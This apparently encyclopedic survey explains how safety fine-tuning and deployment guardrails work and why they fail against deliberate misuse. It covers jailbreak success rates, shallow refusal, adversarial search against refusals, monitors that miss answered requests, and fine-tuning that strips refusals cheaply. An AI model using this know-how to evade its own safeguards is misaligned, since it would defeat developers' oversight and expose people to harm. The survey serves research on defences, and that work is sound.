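# Limits of safety fine-tuning and deployment guardrails against deliberate misuse of language models

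## The two layers of defence and who controls them

A large language model is a program that has learned to write by training on a very large body of text. People use these models to draft letters, write software and look things up, but some people want help with a fraud or a cyberattack. The companies that build the models try to withhold that kind of help in two ways. They train the model itself to decline harmful requests, which is a *model-level safeguard*, and they put checks around the service through which people reach it, which are *system-level safeguards*, or guardrails.

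Developers have recently come to rely more on both layers. The second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025), a scientific review that began with a 2023 summit of governments, recorded that three leading developers had strengthened the safeguards on new models. The developers could not rule out from their own tests that these models would help someone make a biological weapon.

### How a model comes to refuse

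The program contains a network of simple units arranged in many layers. Each connection between two units has a number, its *weight*, which sets how strongly one unit affects the other. The weights hold everything the model has learned. Anyone with the weights, the software to run them and enough computing power has a working copy of the model.

Developers set the weights in stages. In *pretraining*, the model predicts the next piece of text in billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights when it predicts badly. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not consistently help users or refuse them. *Fine-tuning* then adjusts the same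 weights using far less data, which the developer has picked for a purpose. *Safety fine-tuning* is the part of fine-tuning that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the classic three-step sequence, as applied to InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant. In the first step, which used some 13,000 prompts, about 40 contractors wrote example answers and the model learned to imitate them. In the second, the contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each of another 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a second network, the *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number that is higher the more likely a contractor would have been to prefer that answer. In the last step, the language model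 answered 31,000 customer prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and a training algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to favour high-scoring answers. This last step is called *reinforcement fine-tuning*, and no human rates answers during it. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

The procedure trains the model towards whatever the raters prefer, with no separate criterion for harm. The InstructGPT raters had instructions to put helpfulness first, so the model in most cases followed the user's instruction even where that could lead to real harm. Ouyang and colleagues called this perhaps the model's greatest limitation. They thought the same technique could teach refusal but left that for later work.

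*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) applied the method directly to harmful requests and replaced most of the human raters with an AI model. The team, at Anthropic, wrote about ten principles in plain language. They took a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to bait a model into bad behaviour. The model answered, criticised its answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The team fine-tuned on the rewritten answers. The model then compared pairs of answers and picked the one that better fitted a principle. The team used these choices, together with human ratings of helpfulness, to train the reward model for the reinforcement learning step.

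The new model was partly a response to a fault in Anthropic's previous assistant. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to nasty questions, so after one such question the assistant could keep dodging for the rest of the conversation. The new model instead explained why it was declining. Both models learned how to refuse from what their raters, human or artificial, rewarded.

*Direct preference optimisation*, introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), achieves a similar result without a separate reward model by training the language model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Recipes from 2026 combine these methods in different ways. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes instructing the model to write refusals, then using them as the preferred answers in its safety training pairs. *Rufus-Air* (2026) keeps a learned reward model for open-ended writing,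 where no rule can check the answer. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes training on example answers, then on preference pairs, and then with reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule scores the answers, as it can in mathematics. All of these recipes store the refusal behaviour in the model's weights, alongside everything it learned in pretraining.

### One request through a hosted service

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a *model*, such as GPT-5, from a *system*, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Most people use models only through such systems. In a *hosted* service, the whole system runs on computers that a company controls, and the user sends text and gets text back.

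Suppose someone asks such a service how a certain toxin damages nerve cells. This is a *dual-use request* because the answer would be useful to both a pharmacology student and a poisoner.

The service's first controls apply to accounts. It can refuse people it has banned, limit how many requests anyone sends, and reserve some capabilities for customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. OpenAI did a version of this for most of Ouyang and colleagues' project, when it admitted API users from a waiting list and applicants stated what they wanted the model for.

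Next, an *input filter* checks the question. This is usually a classifier, a separate and often smaller model that only sorts text into acceptable and unacceptable. If the question passes, it goes to the language model, typically with standing instructions from whoever runs the service. The model then answers or, because of its refusal training, declines. An *output filter* checks any answer and can block it before it reaches the user. If either filter or the model blocks the student, the result is a *false refusal*, and the student may have no way of telling which of them caused it.

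The service also logs the exchange. Software or staff can later search the logs for patterns that no single message shows, and the company can warn the user or close the account. This review can cover weeks of conversation, while a filter may have only one exchange to work from. Unlike a filter, though, it happens too late to withhold answers the user has already received.

The Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most capable models. It says they are needed because training the model to behave, which is the first line of defence, does not yet prevent all misuse. The classifiers use computing time and slow the service down, so developers have begun to add monitors that read the model's internal activity and need less computation. Bengio and colleagues list other things an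 operator can monitor, including the written reasoning that many models produce before they answer.

### Who holds which layer

The *developer* trains the model. The *host* owns or rents the machines it runs on. For the best-known chat services, the developer is also the host. A *third-party deployer* is anyone else who runs a model, for private use or for customers. The *user* types the request.

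These roles determine who can switch a safeguard on or off. For example, a shop may put a chatbot on its website by sending each customer's question to the developer's servers. The shop writes the chatbot's standing instructions, but the model stays on the developer's machines, so the developer can still filter and log traffic and cut off access. Ouyang and colleagues recognised in 2022 that this arrangement is attractive but lets the provider decide for everyone which uses to allow.

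An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. (It need not be open source, since the developer may keep the training data and code private.) The download includes the model's trained refusals but not the developer's filters, logs or bans. A developer can publish filters for others to use, as Meta does with its Llama models, but someone has to install them and leave them on. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026) points out that a model's downstream behaviour may depend on the system prompt, safety layers and fine-tuning that the deployer chooses. Open-weight models are also capable enough to interest serious criminals. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best of them trailed the best closed models by less than a year.

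As a middle case, some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through an API. The customer supplies training examples, the developer's machines adjust the weights, and the customer uses the altered model without receiving a copy. The developer still controls the system-level safeguards, but the customer's examples can change the safety behaviour trained into the model.

### The person these defences have to stop

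Deliberate misuse is when a person who wants to do harm uses a model to help them do it. They can try again after a refusal, as often as the service allows and then perhaps from another account. If the model is open-weight or they have fine-tuning access, they may also be able to change its weights.

Deliberate misuse differs from two other kinds of failure, malfunction and misalignment. A model that gives a patient the wrong dose has malfunctioned, and nobody intended the result. A model that pursues its own aims against the wishes of the people responsible for it is *misaligned*, and the danger comes from the model itself. In deliberate misuse, the model may be working perfectly, understanding the request and carrying it out well. Progress on the other two problems can make misuse worse. Ouyang and colleagues conceded that a model that is better at following its users' intentions is also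 easier to misuse.

It is unclear how well a defence designed around ordinary users holds against someone intent on misuse. The people behind InstructGPT's training data seem to have been ordinary users. Of the customer prompts that contractors sorted by type, 45.6% asked the model to generate text and another 11.2% asked it to brainstorm, and over 96% of the whole dataset was in English. Later developers have worked with more hostile material. Bai and colleagues used crowdworkers' attempts to bait the model, and Bengio and colleagues describe *adversarial training*, in which the developer collects attacks and trains the model to resist them, as almost universal on leading models. But crowdworkers posing as attackers have no stake in the answer, and developers can train only against kinds of failure that they already have examples of.

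A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model or service to give help that its safeguards are meant to withhold. The usual measure of how well jailbreaks work is the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests in a test that get a compliant answer. This rate depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. If a single attempt works one time in a hundred and attempts are independent, someone who makes a hundred attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. A rate for single attempts therefore describes a casual user much better than a persistent one. The rate also doesn't measure the quality of the answers, and a compliant answer can be wrong or no better than a search engine's.

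In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) surveyed RLHF when it had just become the main way of preparing models for release. They reported that it had not made models robust to jailbreaks. They added that a model can perform well in training and in a wide range of situations but still fail badly against an adversary who searches for its weaknesses, especially one who has the weights. They nevertheless classed this as a tractable problem, one that better technique within RLHF could address.

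Three years later that looks somewhat hopeful. Bengio and colleagues found that attacks had become harder and succeeded less often, but still at a relatively high rate. One public exercise they cite collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They call the contest a game of cat and mouse, in which developers patch the weaknesses attackers find and attackers then find others.

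Since neither layer is reliable alone, both surveys recommend stacking them, an approach called *defence in depth*. Casper and colleagues add the condition that the layers should fail on different requests. Suppose a model answers one harmful request in ten and a filter misses one in ten. If the two fail independently, one request in a hundred gets through both, but if they fail on the same requests, one in ten gets through and the filter adds nothing. Some evidence suggests that real systems are close to the second case. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) found that all the monitors tested were worse at catching requests the model answers than those it would have refused. It counted a request as answered if any of eight tries succeeded.

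## Why safety training hides abilities instead of removing them

Reinforcement fine-tuning, the last step of the classic training sequence, pushes a model towards answers that score well while keeping it close to the model it started from. Because of this constraint, training can make harmful answers rare but not impossible.

### What the training maximises

Write π(y|x) for the probability that a model π gives the answer y to the prompt x. *Direct Preference Optimization* states the objective that RLHF usually maximises:

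E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

In the first term, r(x,y) is the reward model's score for an answer, and E averages that score over the training prompts and the model's answers to them. In the second term, π_ref is the starting model, normally the one that has just learned to imitate example answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the starting one. It is the logarithm of the ratio of an answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the trained model's answers. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically. The developer chooses β, which sets how much each unit of divergence lowers the objective.

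Developers include this penalty because a reward model is accurate only on answers like those it learned from. A language model whose answers move too far from these can get high scores for bad answers, or collapse into giving a single high-scoring answer repeatedly.

For each prompt, the model that maximises the objective is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, rewrite the objective for one prompt as β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first part is the same for every π, and a divergence cannot be negative, so the best choice is to make the divergence zero by setting π equal to π*. Direct preference optimisation skips the reinforcement learning but aims at the same optimum.

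The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β), which is positive for any finite reward, so an answer that was possible before training is still possible afterwards. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. In these terms, finite evidence against an answer can make it very unlikely but cannot rule it out.

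The formula also implies that training does not change the quality of the hidden answers if the reward model gives every compliant answer to a harmful request the same low score. Training then shrinks the probabilities of all these answers by the same factor, so a competent answer stays as likely relative to an incompetent one as it was before. When the trained model does comply, which is rare, it is as able as the starting model. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the most capable models they tested lost little ability once their refusals had failed, which is close to what the formula implies.

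The claim that a model could still produce harmful text after safety training is a weak one on its own, because a language model assigns some probability to every string of text. Even a model that had never seen any chemistry could in principle write a correct chemistry textbook by chance. The risk depends on how small training makes the probability of harmful text and how many attempts an attacker gets.

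### A worked example

Suppose the starting model complies with a harmful request half the time, and refusing earns a reward 1 higher than complying. After ideal training, the odds of compliance are exp(−1/β) to 1.

| β | Chance of compliance per try | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 independent tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.67% | 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 0.0045% | 4.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.0000002% | 0.0002% |

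An attacker needs about 100 tries for an even chance of success when β is 0.2, and about 15,000 when β is 0.1. Halving β squares the odds against compliance, and so does doubling the reward gap, because the formula depends only on the ratio of the two. A developer can therefore, in principle, make compliance with a given request as rare as it likes. But lowering β also weakens the penalty that keeps all the model's other answers close to those of the original model.

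Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured in real models what this table illustrates. They gave five small, safety-trained open-weight models 313 plainly worded harmful requests, without any jailbreak. When Llama-3.1-8B picked the most likely next word at every step, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most resistant of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Llama's result implies that for most requests the chance of a harmful answer per try was very roughly one in ten thousand or more, which is near the middle row of the table.

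Some of those successes may be mistakes by the software that judged the answers, since it had 10,000 to assess and could be wrong about any of them. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 harmful requests to an older Llama model 100 times each, unaltered and at a common default setting. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes. A stricter judge, which also checked whether an answer was specific and convincing, counted 25. That is still far from zero, and Nguyen and colleagues call what they saw "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion".

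The same arithmetic applies to a company whose model answers billions of requests, even if no single user is persistent. A small test before release can easily miss an answer that turns up one time in a million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that the highest probabilities of failure seen in a test grow predictably with the number of requests, which made it possible to forecast rare failures at up to about a thousand times the volume tested.

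### What the formula leaves out

Real training stops before it reaches the optimum. It also adjusts one set of weights that serves every prompt, so it cannot set the odds for each request separately. Treating tries as independent and equally likely to succeed is also a simplification. Nguyen and colleagues point out that requests differ in difficulty, and that the odds can change from one try to the next when an attacker learns from each failure.

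The biggest omission is how the model behaves on prompts unlike the training data. The objective averages the reward over training prompts only, so behaviour on other prompts depends on how well the training generalises. In the worked example, a request in an unfamiliar form might succeed 0.0045% of the time, or half the time, as it did before training, or even more often. Attackers choose their own prompts, so they have a strong reason to use unfamiliar ones.

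Unfamiliar prompts are easy to find. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) note in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* that safety training sets are often much smaller and less varied than pretraining data, so a model can understand many requests in forms that its safety training never covered. Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even with no intent to attack the model, could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

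In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and Wies (2023) proved within their mathematical framework that, for any behaviour a model has some finite probability of showing, there are prompts that trigger it. The probability of success rises with the length of the prompt. Training that weakens a behaviour without removing it is therefore not safe against someone who searches for the right prompt. The theorem shows only that such prompts exist. An attacker must also find one with the resources they have, and most of the practical argument about safety training is over how difficult that is.

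*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument based on research on reasoning, where reinforcement learning seems to change how often a model uses abilities from pretraining rather than give it new ones. If safety training works the same way, it makes existing patterns of refusal more likely without removing the ability to write harmful content.

### Where refusal sits in the model

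A model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each based on the tokens before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. They call this *shallow safety alignment*.

The study compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which have had safety training, with the base versions, which have not. On 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Making the Llama base model begin its answers with "I cannot" cut its rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 16.4%, and a slightly longer opening, which apologised and then refused, cut it to 2.1%. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that an answer that starts as a refusal usually continues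 as one, so safety training could get most of its effect by teaching the model to open with a refusal.

To test whether safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, Qi and colleagues measured the KL divergence between chat and base models at each token of a set of harmful answers. The divergence was much larger over the first few tokens than later on. Consistent with this, the Llama chat model continued a harmful answer 42.1% of the time when given its first five tokens, and 57.0% of the time when given its first 40. Without such an opening, its rate of harmful answers on the same benchmark was zero.

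Neither stage of training teaches the model much beyond opening with a refusal. People who write example answers do not start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through, so the examples do not contain that pattern. In the reinforcement step, the model is scored on its own answers, and once it reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces the harmful continuations that would earn a low score.

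*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical explanation. A training example changes the weights most where the model predicted it badly. Once a refusal has begun, the base model predicts the rest of it fairly well, so training on the later tokens changes the weights little. The paper proves that if the base model gives the next token a probability above 1 − ε, then the gradient of its predictions at that point (how strongly they respond to a change in the weights) is below a constant times √(2ε). In the two Llama models measured, the probabilities rose sharply after the first few tokens but settled closer to 0.5 than to 1, so the proof describes a tendency of real models rather than their exact behaviour.

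If shallowness is the fault, deeper training should help. To test this, Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples in which the answer starts off harmful, for up to 100 tokens, and then breaks off into a refusal. They left out the harmful opening half of the time during training, and mixed in ordinary instructions to keep the model useful. After this training, the Llama chat model continued a five-token harmful opening only 2.8% of the time, and a 40-token one 4.5% of the time. Its scores on general tests barely changed. The training helped most with harmful openings, which the new examples had taught the model to recover from. It helped less against inputs that a computer search had optimised to defeat refusal, where the attack success rate fell from 65.6% to 19.0% on one set of requests and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another.

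Jain and colleagues looked for the changes in a model's weights that produce refusals. They built an artificial language in which each instruction pairs a task with an object, because whether a request is harmful depends on both. Designing a bicycle is harmless, and so is recounting the history of bombs, but designing a bomb is not. They trained small models on this language, gave them safety training, and compared the weights before and after. The changes were small and barely affected how the models processed safe inputs, but they pushed unsafe inputs in directions that the original weights hardly used. As a result, safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters inside the network.

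Successful jailbreaks produced internal activity much like that of safe inputs. The learned change barely affected them, and the model followed the instruction as if it were harmless. When the researchers made the learned change larger than training had made it, the model with the weakest safety training resisted jailbreaks better and did no worse on safe tasks. This is good evidence that the change causes refusal. These experiments used an artificial language much simpler than English, but the researchers found similar clusters and weight changes in Llama-2 and Llama-3.

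Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal in the chat models they studied depended on a small part of the model's internal activity. Anyone who can train a model further can easily remove a safeguard this small.

### A ban on the word "purple"

Many of these failures could come from the difficulty of defining "harmful". If the people and programs that label the training data disagree about borderline cases, the model can hardly learn a sharp rule. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) removed that difficulty by defining an answer as unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple". Nobody can dispute whether an answer breaks this rule, so any failure has to come from the way training enforces it.

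The team generated 3,552 questions that invite the forbidden word, such as what colour red and blue make, and used most of them to train three chat models with 7 billion parameters each. Before this training, the models avoided the word between 11% and 15% of the time on 285 questions held back for testing. After direct preference optimisation, all three avoided it every time and still gave sensible answers.

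The researchers then used an automated search to find text that, when added to a question, would make the models say "purple" again. With this text in place, the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. The researchers next gave the models adversarial training, using ten such additions. The models then resisted new additions of the same kind 100% of the time. But when the researchers ran the search again on these retrained models, the defence worked only 0% to 8.7% of the time.

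Each round of training made the attack harder but did not prevent it. On one model, the search took about 100 steps before any training against the word, 500 after the first round and 2,300 after the adversarial round. The attackers also had the models' weights, which users of a hosted service do not have, although attacks developed on one model often work on others.

A simple program can still enforce the ban completely by blocking every answer that contains the word. But the program depends on a perfect definition of what is banned, and nobody has one for real harms.

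### Training on attacks

Results from 2026 are better than those of the Purple Problem, at least against fixed attacks. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested a method for strengthening refusal against an attacker who sends random variations of a request until one works. With 7,200 tries per request, the attack success rate fell from 98.0% to 14.0% on Llama-2-7B and from 82.0% to 12.0% on Gemma-2-2B. On Gemma, one other method matched that result and two did slightly better, at 8.0% and 10.0%.

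For one rival method on Llama, the attack's success rate rose from 17.3% after 1,200 tries to only 22.0% after 7,200. If every request had the same small chance per try, as in the worked example, the rate would have reached about 68%. So the training seems to have blocked this attack almost completely for most requests and left a minority exposed. This is much better for a developer than a small chance of failure on every request. However, the attack varies its inputs at random and does not search for the new model's particular weaknesses. That kind of search defeated the adversarial training in the Purple Problem.

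Another approach builds on the model's existing refusals of plainly worded harmful requests. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs 100 harmful requests with disguised versions of them, and trains the model to respond to the disguised version as it would to the plain one. This suits the problem well because the disguise changes the form of the request but not its purpose. However, the test used 100 new requests in the same format as the training set, so it can show whether the training carries over to new subjects, but not how far it carries over to new kinds of disguise.

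### Reasoning about the policy before answering

Deliberative alignment tries to make safety training generalize better by teaching the model the rules themselves. OpenAI introduced the method in *Deliberative alignment* (2024) for its reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The paper attributes earlier failures to models having to respond at once, even in difficult cases, and having to infer the safety policy from thousands of labelled examples without ever reading it.

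Training starts with a reasoning model that has been trained to be helpful but not on any safety data. The developer gives this model a prompt together with the relevant part of the written policy, and the model produces reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer. A reward model that is also given the policy filters out poor examples. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the remaining examples, so that it has to recall the rules without being given them. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards answers that fit the policy.

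OpenAI reported that its o1 model refused more jailbreaks and fewer harmless requests that sounded dangerous than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It said that the training generalised strongly to situations outside the training data. This is plausible because a model that works out what a disguised request is asking for can apply the rule to its meaning, even if it has never seen that disguise. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* supports this explanation. It found that training models directly on refusals led them to rely on superficial shortcuts, while training them to reason from written guidelines made them much more robust to unfamiliar attacks.

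However, training a model to reason about safety does not replace the underlying model. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six smaller models on safety reasoning written by seven reasoning models. The smaller models learned to reason about safety but still gave unsafe answers. In a large share of these cases, more than half of the model's eight answers to the same request were safe. The model's internal activity was also closer to the base model's when its answer was unsafe than when it was safe, as one would expect if training had made the old behaviour less likely without removing it.

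Pathmanathan and Huang used this observation to build a defence that generates eight answers to each request and keeps the one whose internal activity least resembles the base model's. The defence cut attack success rates by an average of 28% to 35% across three benchmarks, and it still helped after a further round of reinforcement learning. But it lowered scores on tests of mathematics and general knowledge by 7.6% and 11.4%, and the operator must generate eight answers for every one used.

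The written reasoning may not even affect whether a model refuses. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) studied four open-weight reasoning models, using 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones in their main tests. They trained a simple classifier that used a model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning to predict whether the model would eventually refuse. Given one request that the model went on to refuse and one that it answered, the classifier rated the refused request as the likelier refusal 84% to 95% of the time. A version that saw only the first word did little better than chance.

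After the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same decision. Many later passages looked like deliberation, switching between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards compliance, but about 74% of passages like these came when the outcome was already almost fixed. When Ri and colleagues turned reasoning off, the decision stayed the same for between 70% and 97% of prompts. Reasoning did not reduce both harmful answers and false refusals in any model. Three of the models became more compliant in general, and GPT-OSS-20B became more likely to refuse.

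These early decisions make the amount of safety reasoning a poor measure of safety. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward safety reasoning and reports significant gains on two benchmarks for a small Qwen model. It also cites the growing length of responses during training as evidence that the model is reasoning more fully. The benchmark gains are better evidence, because longer reasoning could just as well be a longer justification of a decision the model had already made. An early decision is not necessarily a bad one, since many requests are plainly harmful or plainly harmless, as Ri and colleagues acknowledge. Their finding also does not refute OpenAI's results for o1, which was not among the four models.

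Ri and colleagues also tested several existing methods for making models reason more carefully about safety. Retraining methods changed the model's behaviour most, but largely by making it refuse more requests of all kinds, including legitimate ones, and they did not meaningfully increase real deliberation.

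## How further training wears safety training away

Unlike a jailbreak, further training changes a model's weights. Refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so a company that trains a model on its own customer letters may weaken its refusals without meaning to. Someone who wants a model that never refuses can weaken them on purpose.

The usual method is *supervised fine-tuning*. The customer supplies prompts with the answers they want, and training adjusts the weights to minimise

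−Σ log p(aᵢ | xᵢ; θ + Δθ)

where xᵢ is a prompt, aᵢ the desired answer, θ the model's weights and Δθ the change to them. The sum covers only the customer's examples. It has no term for harmful requests and, unlike the RLHF objective, normally no penalty for moving away from the starting model. Nothing in it protects refusal.

### The experiments of 2023

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned the open-weight Llama-2-7B-Chat and, through OpenAI's paid service, GPT-3.5 Turbo. They collected 330 harmful instructions covering the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, and had GPT-4 score the models' answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers that scored 5 before and after fine-tuning. Alpaca and Dolly, two popular collections of ordinary instructions and answers, represent the data an honest customer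 might use.

| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. For Llama, training on ten examples took only five updates to the weights. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the models had not just memorised answers. According to a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), this training removes guardrails and exposes behaviour that was already there.

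Ordinary data did less damage. The damage generally grew when each update moved the weights further or drew on fewer examples, and it was consistently worse for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories.

Working with OpenAI, Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023) found in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, was no more resistant. After training on 340 examples, it gave harmful answers to 94.9% of 59 test requests, up from 6.8%. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 82.0% to 81.3%. The team put the total cost at under $245, more than half of it for people to write the requests. However, the test requests came from the same sources as the training requests, and when asked directly, the model complied with only ten of 16 harder requests of other kinds. OpenAI responded by filtering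 some harmful inputs, but the team's training examples still passed the checks when the paper appeared.

### A drift into sensitive directions

Harmful examples unsurprisingly teach a model to be harmful, but the result for Alpaca and Dolly is harder to explain. Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that training for helpfulness might conflict with it. Shallow safety alignment offers another reason, since safety behavior that depends on an answer's first few words is easy to overwrite. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, tried to derive the damage from the mathematics of training.

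Training on unrelated data can wear away a model's safety training, and it is puzzling that it does. Researchers have found that deleting a particular 3% of a model's weights destroys its safety, while deleting a random 3% has little effect. Safety therefore seems to depend on a few *directions* (particular combinations of changes to the weights) out of billions. If *d* of *n* directions are sensitive, a step in a random direction has on average only *d/n* of its squared length in them. For a thousand sensitive directions in a model with 7 billion weights, that is one part in 7 million, so training on unrelated data should be harmless.

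To measure the damage, Springer and colleagues assume that the safety-trained model already answers harmful requests exactly as its developer wants. The damage, Δu, is then the KL divergence between the original model and the fine-tuned one on those requests. It is zero at the start and cannot be negative, so the original model sits at the bottom of a valley. For small changes to the weights,

Δu ≈ ½ Δθᵀ F Δθ

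where F, the *Fisher information matrix*, records how sharply the model's answers to these requests change as the weights move in each direction. A step along a sharply curved direction does a lot of damage, and the same step along a flat one does almost none.

The argument then needs three conditions to hold together:

1. *Low-rank sensitivity:* nearly all of the curvature in F lies in a few directions.
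2. *Initial orthogonality:* the gradient g of the new task's error, which sets the first training step, has almost no component in those directions.
3. *Curvature coupling:* as the weights move, g turns towards the sensitive directions. A number γ sets the minimum strength of this effect.

After training for a short time t, the weights have moved by approximately

−t·g + (t²/2)·(∇g)g

The first term is the straight path that training would follow if g never changed, and it has no component in the sensitive directions. The second term arises because g changes direction during training, and it moves the model into the sensitive directions. This movement grows with t², and damage grows with the square of the movement, so damage grows with t⁴.

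Under this law, doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16, so only a sixteenth of the final damage has occurred halfway through training. Springer and colleagues think this is why safety can seem to fail suddenly. With harmful examples, damage would grow with t², which is faster than t⁴ early on, because their gradient points into the sensitive directions from the start.

The theory also suggests why some defences fail. A developer who checks only the first training step will miss the drift. Blocking a fixed set of directions helps for longer, but the sensitive directions shift as the weights change.

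The loss of safety that Springer and colleagues call "structurally inevitable" is inevitable only where all three conditions hold. They did not measure curvature coupling, which would take too much computation, and they did not plot damage against training time to look for the t⁴ curve. The approximation for Δu also leaves out terms that can grow with t³, which would outweigh t⁴ in the earliest steps. The t⁴ law holds only if these terms nearly vanish, as they do if the initial direction has no first-order effect on the model's answers to harmful requests.

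They did test low-rank sensitivity by estimating F from the gradients on 100 safe answers, and found that a few directions dominated. But an estimate made from 100 gradients, one per answer, can have at most 100 curved directions, so some concentration was guaranteed.

A second experiment tested whether overlap with the sensitive directions predicts damage. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and scored their answers to 520 harmful requests from 1 to 5. When training adjusted all the weights, bad medical advice raised Qwen's average from 1.24 to 3.86 and Llama's from 1.11 to 3.65. A hundred school maths problems raised Qwen's to 3.42 but Llama's to only 1.38. The overlap score was much lower for the harmless datasets than for most of the harmful ones. This fits Llama better than Qwen, where the maths problems did nearly as much damage as the medical advice. The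 overlap score did not work for *low-rank adaptation*, a popular method that saves computing resources by training only a small add-on to the weights. Calculating the score also requires the finished change in weights, so a developer could use it in place of a safety test but would still have to train the model first.

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) offers a rival account, also based on the Fisher matrix. It reports that harmless datasets without outliers break safety about as much as those with them. Until recently, the dominant explanation was that these outliers, a few unusual examples, push against the safety training. The paper's result implies that they can cause the damage but are not necessary for it. The paper locates the change in the network's late layers. The model still represents a request as harmful internally, but that representation no longer reliably leads to a refusal.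 The paper also finds that safety training makes the relevant geometry flatter, which is hard to reconcile with a theory that attributes safety's fragility to sharp curvature.

### How much similar data matters

A simpler idea is that new training damages safety most when its data resembles the data that taught the model to refuse. To test this, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, trained base versions of Llama-2 on ordinary conversations together with examples of safe answers to harmful prompts. For each task used in later fine-tuning, they chose the 1,000 or 5,000 safety examples that most resembled the task data, the same number that least resembled it, or a random set. They measured resemblance by comparing a model's internal activity on the two kinds of data.

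The researchers then trained the models on the later task and measured how often the answers to harmful requests were unsafe. Dissimilar safety data lowered this rate by up to 10.33 percentage points. The largest drop was for Llama-2-13B trained to summarise chat messages, where the rate was 80.33% with the 5,000 most similar safety examples and 70.00% with the least similar.

Part of that gap may predate the summarising task. Before any later training, the 13B models built on similar data already gave unsafe answers 16.67% of the time on average, against 10.33% for those built on dissimilar data. The smaller Llama-2-7B allows a cleaner comparison because its versions started almost level, at 7.00% and 6.67%. The gap between them was 3.3 points after the summarising task and 5 points after Alpaca. After training on 100 explicitly harmful examples, the model with dissimilar safety data did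 slightly worse, giving unsafe answers 69.67% of the time against 67.00%.

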